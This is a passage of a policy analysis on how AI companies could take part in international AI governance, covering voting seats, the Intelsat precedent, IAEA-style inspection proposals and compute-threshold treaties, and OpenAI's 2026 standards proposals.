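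Companies have the easiest access to the texts that carry the least weight. The common understandings are the most important document the Dialogue is due to produce, and López told reporters that member states would decide them. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, who will run the consultations, took up their posts in October 2026. They must take companies' contributions into account, but the resolution does not require them to explain how they have done so.

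If the final text contains an idea that a company proposed, it may be impossible to tell whether the idea came from that company. Guterres called in July for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Altman's requests in September were very similar. If governments agree on common testing methods in 2027, OpenAI and the Secretary-General could both claim some of the credit. The co-chairs could make ideas easier to trace by publishing a short list of the proposals they received, who made them, and which ones reached the consultations.

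Companies that speak in public can also be held to what they say, a risk that panel members and reviewers mostly avoid. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own in the past and would do so again. Governments can now quote this to him when OpenAI releases its next model. The speeches gave governments little new evidence. For example, Altman mentioned a model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which OpenAI had already announced.

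A company that wants to influence the common understandings would do better to persuade a government than to make another speech. For the Geneva session, member states only had to send the UN a diplomatic note listing their delegates, and governments at other UN conferences have often included people from industry. If a government did the same for the consultations in 2027, a company employee could attend as one of its delegates, even though accredited companies would be excluded.

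## A vote for companies

A vote would let a company help pass or block a decision, rather than only speak at a UN meeting and depend on governments to take up its ideas. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue gives companies a vote. Proposals for other AI bodies occasionally come close to giving them one, usually when the body would hand out money or build AI systems.

### Voting constituencies

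Companies would most plausibly vote as a constituency, a group that shares one seat, as they already do on the boards of some global health funds. The group chooses a representative, agrees on a position before each meeting, and can replace the representative if she departs from it.

A voting seat is very different from an advisory seat. A company scientist on the UN's Panel speaks for herself and can change her mind during a discussion. A board member who represents a constituency answers to that group, and her vote counts even if the board finds her arguments weak. Nobody expects her to be impartial, so the board has to limit her influence mainly through the number of seats and the voting rules.

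It is also unclear who could speak for all companies. The Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* criticises existing frameworks for assuming a unified private sector that does not exist. OpenAI and Hugging Face want different things, and thousands of smaller firms buy what the large developers sell. The small firms would choose the board member if each firm had an equal say, while the frontier companies would if money decided. Separate constituencies for developers and for businesses that use AI would help, but would require another seat.

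### The global fund for AI

The fund for poorer countries proposed by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI comes closest to offering companies a vote. The recommendation mentions only an "independent governance structure", but further on in the text, the Advisory Body asked for board members from government, the private sector, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. It didn't set the number of seats or the voting rules. Board members normally vote, so this probably meant a vote for at least one company, though that company could be a bank or a telephone operator rather than an AI company such as Google.

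Secretary-General Guterres's more detailed plan was less favorable to companies. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), he proposed a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and other groups, including representatives of the countries that would benefit. He did not name companies among its members. Smaller donors and civil society would give their views through a separate advisory group, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests".

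But companies might join the committee as donors. Guterres suggested that a consortium of large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. On transactions worth $1 trillion, that would be $100 million to $500 million, a large sum for a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The plan does not specify whether the consortium would sit on the committee with the other donors. If it did, its members would in effect have bought a vote on which countries get computing power, and perhaps on which company supplies it.

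The fund does not exist yet. In February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion and said the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that in July he was still promising to present recommendations soon.

### Intelsat, where a company cast the American vote

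Intelsat is a precedent for a private company voting in an international organisation. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tells Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

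The US Congress had created a company called Comsat two years earlier. Telecommunications carriers owned half its shares and the public owned the rest. Each group had six of the 15 directors, and the president appointed the other three. Comsat managed the satellite system for Intelsat's first 15 years. It was also the American signatory to Intelsat's operating agreement, so it cast the country's votes with guidance from the US government.

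Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without Comsat's votes. On 14 kinds of important decision, Comsat also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if they sided with Comsat, the Europeans could only delay a launch.

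Members made most decisions unanimously, but the voting shares probably still mattered, because people negotiate differently when they know who would win a vote. In 1973 permanent agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to move management from Comsat to Intelsat itself. They also gave each state one vote in an assembly, while Comsat and the other countries' telecommunications operators voted in a separate meeting, with votes weighted by their use of the system.

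Intelsat is a limited precedent for giving frontier AI companies a vote, because Comsat voted on behalf of the United States. Congress had designed Comsat partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a satellite monopoly. AT&T could own shares in Comsat but had no vote of its own in Intelsat. The closest equivalent today would be a new American company in which OpenAI, Google and others held shares and chose some of the directors.

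### An Intelsat for AI, without the company vote

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is explicitly a work in progress but unusually specific about votes.

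Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and eight other founding countries would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules on training advanced models. Companies and other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies would get a share of the profits, but they "do not receive voting rights". Only countries would sit on the board of governors. Forethought expects this to make the project more legitimate and easier for governments to accept.

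Another good reason for this restriction is that the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and a company with a vote could use it to help hire itself.

Shares without votes can still change the balance between states. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. As a safeguard, the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding countries to agree, but its draft treaty omits this condition. Including non-voting shares in the total would also solve the problem.

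### Bremmer and Suleyman's case for a place at the table

Two months before Ian Bremmer joined the Advisory Body, he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was running Inflection AI at the time, published an influential essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). They observed that a handful of private companies controlled the most advanced AI and were almost alone in understanding it. They concluded that any agreement without those companies would fail, and that companies should therefore take part in international summits and sign any agreements on AI.

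They did not propose giving companies a vote. They thought companies should not have the same rights as states or a say in everything, and that states should "always retain final veto power over policy decisions". They also wanted governments to guard against companies using political influence for their own benefit. One of the bodies they proposed, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to AI crises and could have dangerous models taken off the internet. It would deal directly with large technology companies, but they modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, whose members are central banks, finance ministries and regulators, not the banks they supervise.

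A signature gives a company less power than a vote does. If a company refuses to sign, the others can go ahead without it, unless the agreement takes effect only once certain companies have joined. But a company that signs makes the promise itself, whereas a treaty between states usually applies to companies only through national law.

In a 2023 essay, Bremmer and Suleyman cited the Partnership on AI as a good example of the mixed forum they wanted. The Partnership's chief executive, Finlay (2026), has since objected to the G7's much narrower table of heads of state and technology executives. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* described it as a conversation "between the powerful and the more powerful". The two positions are compatible, since Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted to include scientists, trade unions and civil society.

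| Body or proposal | Do companies vote? | What else would they get? |
|---|---|---|
| Global fund for AI, Advisory Body's version | Probably, through private-sector board members | A part in overseeing the fund |
| Global fund for AI, Guterres's version | Only if company donors join the steering committee | Possibly a place in an advisory group |
| Intelsat from 1964 | Yes, but Comsat voted for the United States | Comsat managed the system |
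| Forethought's AGI project | No | Shares, profits and development contracts |
| Bremmer and Suleyman's plan | No | Places at summits and a signature on agreements |

### How many votes it takes to block a decision

A vote's power depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose a board has 12 states and 3 companies with one vote each, everyone votes, and the companies vote together.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | What companies need to block | What states would need on a board of 12 states alone |
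|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 of 15 | All 3 companies and 5 states | 6 states |
| Two-thirds of all seats | 10 of 15 | All 3 companies and 3 states | 5 states |
| Two-thirds of each group | 8 of 12 states and 2 of 3 companies | 2 companies | 5 states |
| Consensus | No objections | 1 company | 1 state |

Under a simple majority, eight members have to vote against a proposal to block it, so the three companies need five states to join them. Under a two-thirds rule, six votes are enough, so the companies need only three states. The two-thirds rule therefore gives the company seats more power to block proposals, though governments might choose it because it seems more cautious.

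Requiring two-thirds of each group to agree lets two companies overrule 12 governments. Under consensus, one company can do so, and an international body that usually works by consensus would therefore need a fallback vote before it admitted companies.

A shared seat would give companies less power. If the three formed a constituency with one vote, the board would have 13 members, and the companies would need six states to vote with them to block a decision under a simple majority, or four under a two-thirds rule. Under a simple majority, the seat would add nothing to the companies' power to block, because six states could block a decision even on a board with no companies. But if each group had to agree separately, the single seat would carry a veto, and two of the three companies could decide how to use it.

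The companies might also vote with their home government. If all three were American and the United States agreed with them, they would need only two more states to block a decision under the two-thirds rule. Bremmer has since addressed this problem in a 2025 essay on the "frightening fusion of tech power and state power", introduced in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*. A board could limit how many of its company members come from one country, although most frontier AI companies are American.

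### Should those who carry out a rule help to make it?

The main argument for giving companies a vote is that those who must carry out a rule should help make it. This argument depends on five premises, some much stronger than others.

#### Companies would have to carry out the rules

If governments require developers to test a model before release, the developers' own engineers will probably run most of the tests. But airlines carry out safety rules and banks carry out capital rules without voting on them. Supporters of a company vote can argue that AI companies are harder to bypass. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that these firms could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain government regulation. An international body would then struggle to change what companies were already doing. This is a good reason to seek their cooperation, but governments can also get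 it by threatening to shut companies out of their markets, as xAI found with Grok.

#### Companies know which rules would work

Companies know their own models best, so a board without them could adopt a test that is easy to cheat or impossible to run. They can share this knowledge without a vote, as Infosys did in Geneva, but they may put more effort into advice when they have some power over the result. A company with a vote can still oppose a testing rule without revealing the test results that worry it, so a board could make the vote conditional on sharing such results with the board's staff.

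#### Companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to make

Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) argues that including companies and other groups is good in itself and also improves outcomes. However, companies may comply more readily because they have chosen lenient rules. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were also considering their own standards body.

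Supporters can answer that having a few votes on a board of states is very different from self-regulation. That is true under a simple majority, but not if two companies can block a rule. Companies may also accept strict rules without a vote. In a survey of 32 private-sector participants for the Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026), the most common view was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for their own organisations and the public. The sample is too small to represent the industry.

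#### Anyone who must obey a rule deserves a say in it

This is the weakest premise, because other people have at least as good a claim. In November 2026, Guterres said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*. Governments already represent a company's owners and employees, so a company vote would represent them twice. Companies could reply that their governments do not always share their views, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests to the Security Council. But many citizens also disagree with their governments and do not get a separate vote at the UN. Adding seats for civil society and poorer countries would make the board fairer, but would not explain why companies need a seat.

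#### Advice is not enough

Even if the other premises hold, they support giving companies a vote only if advice would not be enough. An adviser can supply the same facts and arguments as a voter. The vote makes a difference when a company's representative has failed to persuade the other members, which is also when the public has most reason to worry about the company's interests. Supporters would say that governments sometimes ignore good advice and adopt rules that nobody can follow.

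A right to delay might meet this concern without giving companies a veto. For example, any two companies could require the board to answer their objection in writing and vote again after 60 days, the period Intelsat used. After that, the states alone would decide.

A full vote for companies is easier to defend on the board of a fund than on a board that sets safety rules. On a fund's board, companies would help spend money that some of them had donated, and they would rarely gain from blocking a grant, as long as they could not vote on purchases from themselves or their competitors. On a board that sets safety rules, blocking a decision usually leaves a company free to carry on as before.

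## The company as the inspected party: proposals for an IAEA for AI

Unlike a company with a vote, which might block a safety rule, an inspected company can only obey the rule, dispute it or break it. No international agency inspects AI companies, and the UN's Advisory Body decided in 2024 not to propose one. But several groups of researchers and one frontier AI company have described what such an agency might do, usually with the IAEA as their starting point.

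### How the IAEA deals with nuclear plants

Only states can join the IAEA. Its statute commits the agency to "due observance of the sovereign rights of States" (FCDO, 1958). All members meet in a General Conference, and a 35-state Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board gives ten of the seats to the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). A strong nuclear industry can therefore help a country onto the Board, but the seat belongs to the government. None of the statute's 23 articles is devoted to the companies that run nuclear plants.

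The IAEA inspects nuclear plants under agreements with each state. The state promises not to divert nuclear material to weapons and uses its own laws to make plant operators do most of the work. An operator measures its material, keeps records and lets inspectors in, while the government sends the official reports to the agency. If the figures are inconsistent, the agency raises this with the government, and its Board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The operator has no seat or vote at the agency and no formal part in the dispute.

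The operator gets some protection for its secrets. The IAEA's standard agreement with states requires it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and its statute forbids staff to disclose them. But Trager and colleagues note that some less advanced states are commonly believed to have used the agency to learn about other countries' technology.

The IAEA also checks what operators tell it. It monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows heavily from nuclear law.

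The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China have them. Copying this exemption would be a serious mistake for an AI agency, because an agency that exempted the states with the most advanced technology would not inspect OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any Chinese frontier AI company.

### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

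The best-known call for an IAEA for AI came from OpenAI, a company that the agency would inspect. In a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence.

The proposed authority would have power over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a project meets safety standards, limit how widely a company deploys a model, and set how securely the company must guard it. The power over deployment is especially strong because it would let an international body decide how many customers a company may serve.

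OpenAI did not choose between a threshold based on capability and one based on computing power, though the choice affects how much inspectors would have to rely on companies. Outsiders can estimate computing power from the number of chips and the electricity they use, and OpenAI thought that tracking chips and electricity might make an IAEA for AI workable. Inspectors would need tests to measure capability, and companies design most of the tests for their own models.

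Companies could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. The post put the systems of 2023 in this category, so OpenAI was asking for strict controls that would not have applied to anything it sold at the time. The exemption was reasonable, since audits would be a heavy burden for small developers with harmless models. But the post gave no number for the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the much stronger models of 2026 would be above it.

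Companies would also voluntarily adopt some of the measures an agency might require before any agency existed, and individual countries would then make those measures compulsory. This would provide some protection early. It would also give companies considerable influence over the eventual rules, because an agency would probably begin with the tests and audits already in use.

The post also leaves unclear who would set its proposed limit on annual growth in AI capability, which "we could collectively agree" with the backing of the new organisation. If "we" means the leading developers, the inspected companies would write the limit and the agency would enforce it. If it means humanity or its governments, companies might have no part in the decision.

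The post does not mention a seat, a vote or an advisory committee for companies. It also does not explain who would employ the inspectors, what they could do with trade secrets, who would punish a violation, or whether a company could appeal against an order to withdraw a model. OpenAI called for strong public oversight in the post but admitted that it did not yet know how to design such oversight. Its more detailed proposals of September 2026 are mainly about standards.

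### Inspecting companies or inspecting governments

Two months after OpenAI's post, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described more and less intrusive ways for an international organisation to monitor compliance. In the least intrusive, developers or governments would report on their own compliance, for instance by registering large training runs. A somewhat stricter organisation would check whether each country had good regulations and enforced them. The strictest would find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

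Four of the paper's 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and a fifth was a contractor for OpenAI. Their proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization could be purely intergovernmental or include other groups, so companies could be members. It might also monitor compliance "either independently or in association with industry groups". If an industry group did the monitoring, companies would in effect be inspecting one another. The paper does not explain how the organisation would prevent them from being lenient.

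Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)", while each government regulated its own companies. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits countries' safety oversight rather than individual airlines. If a country's oversight is inadequate, the United States can ban its airlines. Similarly, certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

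Under this plan, international inspectors would probably never inspect a frontier company in the United States or China. The organisation would inspect companies directly only if a government asked it to, which would mainly help small countries that cannot afford their own regulator. The plan thus suits frontier companies, and two of its 12 authors worked at Microsoft. But they also had a good public-interest reason for it, since the more foreigners examine an advanced model, the more likely its dangerous secrets are to spread.

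A company could still lose its foreign customers through no fault of its own. If the US regulator overlooked violations by one developer and the international organisation withdrew the country's certificate, the import ban would apply to every American developer.

Other researchers want international inspectors in data centres. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, wrote a far more detailed draft. MIRI's later *Summary* (2026) outlines the draft's fifteen articles, which aim to reduce that risk "stably and verifiably".

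The draft would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations (arithmetic steps performed by the chips) and monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>. Trager and colleagues give the same 10<sup>24</sup> figure as an example of where licensing, rather than a ban, could begin. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold by mid-2025, so the draft would stop the frontier companies' main work, apart from special exemptions.

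### What companies would have to do, and what they could ask for

Both detailed plans would also impose duties on businesses other than frontier AI companies. Trager and colleagues would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and require their operators to report customers who train frontier models. Some cloud companies also develop AI, so they could have to report on their competitors. Scher and colleagues would extend monitoring to chip factories and some of their suppliers.

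Under the MIRI draft, a data centre's owner could keep its chips and use them to run existing AI services, but would have to accept cameras, on-site inspectors and perhaps a device for switching the chips off remotely. The United States and China could place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research, interview researchers and track where those researchers work.

Companies would get very little say in return. The draft sets up an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. Neither has an industry advisory committee, and the Council may invite only states as guests to its debates. Companies could not gain influence as donors either, since the Council's members pay for the regular budget.

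The draft's only formal opening for companies is in its rules on research. A division of the Technical Body, with a representative from each state, decides which kinds of AI research to prohibit. Researchers and organisations can ask it to explain or change a rule. This would help a company that had found a safe technique that the rules prohibit. The draft also doesn't stop governments from naming company scientists as their representatives on the division.

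Trager and colleagues would give companies a larger role. The international organisation would write its standards "in cooperation with firms and national regulators". They suggested a board of experts, civil society representatives and states, with no place reserved for companies, but they also considered a public-private partnership like the global health funds, where companies sit on the board. They called capture by industry a constant concern for standards organisations, and offered as a model a forestry body whose members vote in three equally weighted chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests.

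None of the three designs gives companies a way to appeal to an international body. This is less of a problem in the plan by Trager and colleagues, because a company could usually challenge its national regulator in a national court. It is more serious in the MIRI draft, where foreign inspectors can stop a company's work.

### One training run, step by step

An American company might need 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train a small language model to answer customers' questions. That is ten times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring and a tenth of its threshold for the ban. At the chip speed given in the draft, 160 Nvidia H100 chips could do the training in about a week.

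#### Who reports it

The company has to keep the chips in a declared facility, because the draft allows no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. The US government has already given the Technical Body a register of the chips in each facility and updates it every 90 days. Before training begins, the government must also report the run, including all the code and data and an estimate of the operations needed. The company would presumably prepare this report, but the state is legally required to submit it.

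#### Who inspects

Staff of the Technical Body examine the code and data, either at the facility or through a secure system. Inspectors representing both the United States and China must then be physically present and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. The inspectors check that the company uses only techniques on an approved list, so the company can't use a new training method until the Technical Body has listed it.

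Once the run has started, the data centre's operator must declare what its chips are doing. Inspectors can compare the declaration with measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and can repeat part of the computation to check that the results match. If the model shows worrying abilities, the Technical Body can order a pause for as long as it considers necessary. It can also test the finished model.

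#### Who sees the trade secrets

The draft's rules protect secrets only in part. Access to the code and data is supervised and logged, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Foreign governments do not get access to the model unless its owner agrees. But the Technical Body can request copies of the model during and after training, and must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. The draft forbids it to "filter or withhold information" from them.

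It is unclear which rule would prevail for the model itself. The company would have to assume that the Chinese government could read the rest of the report, including descriptions of training data and methods. A Chinese company would have the same worry about the U.S. government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept that risk because neither government would trust the other's word.

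#### Who rules on a breach

If the Chinese inspectors suspect the company of using an unlisted technique, China raises the matter with the US government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The company can defend itself only through its government. If China is not satisfied, the Executive Council decides, and its decisions require consensus.

The United States would therefore help judge a company under its own jurisdiction and could apparently block a finding against it. The Council has no recusal rule. As long as the US government supports the company, this power to block would protect it better than an appeal would. It could also be used to prevent a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site, which requires the Council's consensus too.

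However, China would not have to accept a deadlock. If it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would allow it to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, a military attack on the data centre. The Council would review the action afterwards. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A company with no such aim that broke the limits could therefore be sabotaged or attacked before anyone had heard its side.

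If the US government agreed with China instead, the Council could demand that the United States give up the hardware or accept stricter monitoring. The company would then have to contest its own government's position domestically.

#### The same company under national regulation

If the threshold in Trager and colleagues' plan were 10<sup>24</sup> operations, this run would need no licence. For a run of twice that size, which the MIRI draft would normally prohibit, the company would describe the data, training method and hardware to its national regulator. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would decide whether the run could go ahead, check that it used the hardware the company had named, and control access to the finished model.

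| | OpenAI | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports a run? | Not stated | The company, to its national regulator | The state, to the Technical Body |
| Who inspects? | An international authority | The national regulator | The Technical Body and inspectors for the US and China |
| Who sees trade secrets? | Not stated | Mainly the national regulator | The Technical Body and, for much of the information, both governments |
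| Who rules on a breach? | Not stated | The national regulator | The Executive Council, in a case against the state |
| Can the company appeal? | Not stated | Probably in national courts | Not under the agreement |

### Would inspectors depend on the companies?

Any of these agencies would face the objection that its inspectors know less than the people they inspect. The IAEA had an easier start because, as Trager and colleagues point out, states were the first to develop nuclear technology, while universities and companies lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. An agency would have to hire from this small group or train its own experts. Ho and colleagues doubt whether drawing safety researchers away from the frontier companies for an international research project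 would be worthwhile, and the same doubt applies to an inspectorate.

How much this matters depends on what the inspectors are checking. To check the size of a training run, they need to know how many chips were running, for how long and at what speed. They can measure much of that themselves, just as nuclear inspectors weigh material and check seals. Deciding whether a new training technique is dangerous takes far more expertise, and its inventors may be the only people who understand it well.

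Thresholds are harder still, because the same amount of computation produces better models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit that is right today will be nine times too high in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The group behind that estimate calculates that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A company that made the next such discovery would know before any inspector that the limit was out of date, and would have a strong commercial reason not to disclose this.

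Trager and colleagues proposed several remedies. Regulators could estimate how efficient training has become by comparing the computation used to train each model with its test scores, without seeing the algorithms. This would work for published progress but not for discoveries that a company has not yet used, because those would not affect any score. Some standards require little secret knowledge. For example, an agency can check whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack without knowing how the company trained it.

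Trager and colleagues looked to the IAEA's experience in Iraq for ways to handle the secrets that an AI agency does need. After the discovery of hidden nuclear sites there in the early 1990s, the IAEA began to use information from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few employees, made them sign confidentiality agreements, punished leaks, and let governments brief the director general in private. It remained able to check what governments told it. An AI agency could receive a company's most sensitive results in the same way. Trager and colleagues still expected leading states to withhold some information that would benefit the public.

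They therefore suggested that an agency could consider a government's proposed standard without being told the technical reasons for it. The United States, for example, might propose a lower threshold without revealing the discovery that made it necessary. This would keep the discovery secret, but other countries could not tell whether the proposal responded to a real danger or would simply hold back their own companies, so they would probably be reluctant to adopt it.

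In the plan by Trager and colleagues, the national regulator acts as a "firewall" between the company and the international organisation, which helps to keep secrets from spreading. But the organisation still depends on the company's experts, through the regulator that relies on them. When the organisation certifies a country, it would have to examine whether the regulator's staff can find a problem that the company has not pointed out.

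Inspectors who spend a year at one facility learn what normal work looks like there. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and Scher and colleagues cite them as a precedent for continuous monitoring of data centres. But resident inspectors may come to sympathise with the people they see every day, so an agency would be wise to rotate them.

The MIRI draft seeks insiders' knowledge more directly. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a violation or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It also requires states to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Company scientists on the UN's Scientific Panel get no such release from their agreements. Under the MIRI draft, an engineer who revealed a secret discovery that made training much cheaper would probably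 be reporting prohibited research. In a system that only licenses large training runs, the same discovery would be legal, and she could lose her job for disclosing it.

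## Companies as partners in writing technical standards

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if someone has defined how to measure compliance with it, and many of the engineers who can do that are employed by the companies that would be inspected. As a standards partner, a company helps draft measurements and methods, and governments decide whether to make them law. OpenAI asked for this arrangement repeatedly in 2026. In November it went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits among themselves.

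### How companies take part in drafting

The best-established way for companies to help write international AI standards is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which shares a committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each country has one member, its national standards organisation, so companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba cannot join. But the national organisations nominate company engineers, who officially serve in a personal capacity and write much of the text. The countries then vote on the final draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

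Other standards groups are less formal or give companies more control. The Internet Engineering Task Force lets anyone join as an individual and takes no formal votes. Companies sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes a standard for recording where an image came from. OpenAI's June 2026 paper *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists all three among the groups the company takes part in.

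A standard has no legal force by itself, but lawmakers can give it some. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company which follows an officially recognised standard complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. Engineers who help write the standard therefore also help settle what the law requires in practice.

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn general standards into specific criteria that an outside assessor can check. This step largely determines how strict a standard is, because it settles details such as how many attempts a model gets at a hacking test. To its credit, OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose such details, including how they tried to draw out the model's abilities and how they checked the result.

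### OpenAI's proposals from May to early September

In May, OpenAI supported a global governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which attributes the story to Bloomberg. Governments would use the body to develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate their policies on high-risk uses. The article doesn't mention a seat for companies.

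OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, was mostly about American law. OpenAI wanted Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Once CAISI had enough staff, companies would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The company would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

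CAISI would also develop measures of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors. Frontier developers would help, along with academics, security agencies and foreign partners. OpenAI also suggested "temporary tours of duty" in government for experienced AI researchers. This resembles a loan of staff, although OpenAI did not say whether companies would keep paying the people they sent.

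For international work, the June plan relied on democratic nations and the network of national AI safety institutes. OpenAI thought the network could develop shared methods and might eventually help governments check whether agreed safeguards were working. The plan also called for stronger export controls on advanced chips. A company can consistently want China to join a standards body while wanting it to have fewer chips, but Beijing might not want to join on those terms.

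Altman returned to the idea of an international body in July, in an article for the *Financial Times*. He proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. The forum would set accepted standards and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Anyone who broke the rules could presumably lose access to the technology. The IAEA has a similar bargain with states over nuclear technology.

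In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked on 9 September for mandatory national rules that would apply only to the few frontier laboratories. He also promised to work with other companies on voluntary standards, which would complement the law but not replace it. He wanted governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when and how AI development should slow or stop.

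### The proposal of 21 September

Two days before Altman addressed the Security Council, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, its most detailed plan for international standards. In it, OpenAI called on the United States to lead the work and to build on the AI safety institutes of other countries. Under the plan, CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK.

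The standards could cover three areas:

- **Automated AI research:** how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and how much research inside a company happens autonomously.
- **Human oversight:** among other things, which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents:** how to classify, track and report them, with common levels of severity.

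The organisers would consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. Constantin does not list campaign groups among those to consult, although industry bodies would help run the process. The standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models.

OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether and how to put the standards into its own law. The three areas also leave out Lehane's thresholds for slowing or stopping development. The second area comes closest, but a company can review a research process and then let it continue.

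OpenAI compared its plan to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up their authority. The comparison leaves out that countries use their shared aviation safety standards to decide which aircraft may fly. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and a national authority can ground it. OpenAI's plan would supply the measurements for such decisions about AI but does not propose that governments make them.

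The agency that OpenAI suggested in 2023 could have inspected a company and limited how widely it deployed a model. Under the September plan, no international body could do either, and a company that failed a test would face consequences only in countries that had written the standard into law. This would be a much lighter burden for companies. It would also benefit governments, which could agree on common measurements without the treaty that an inspectorate would probably need. An inspectorate created later could use the same measurements.

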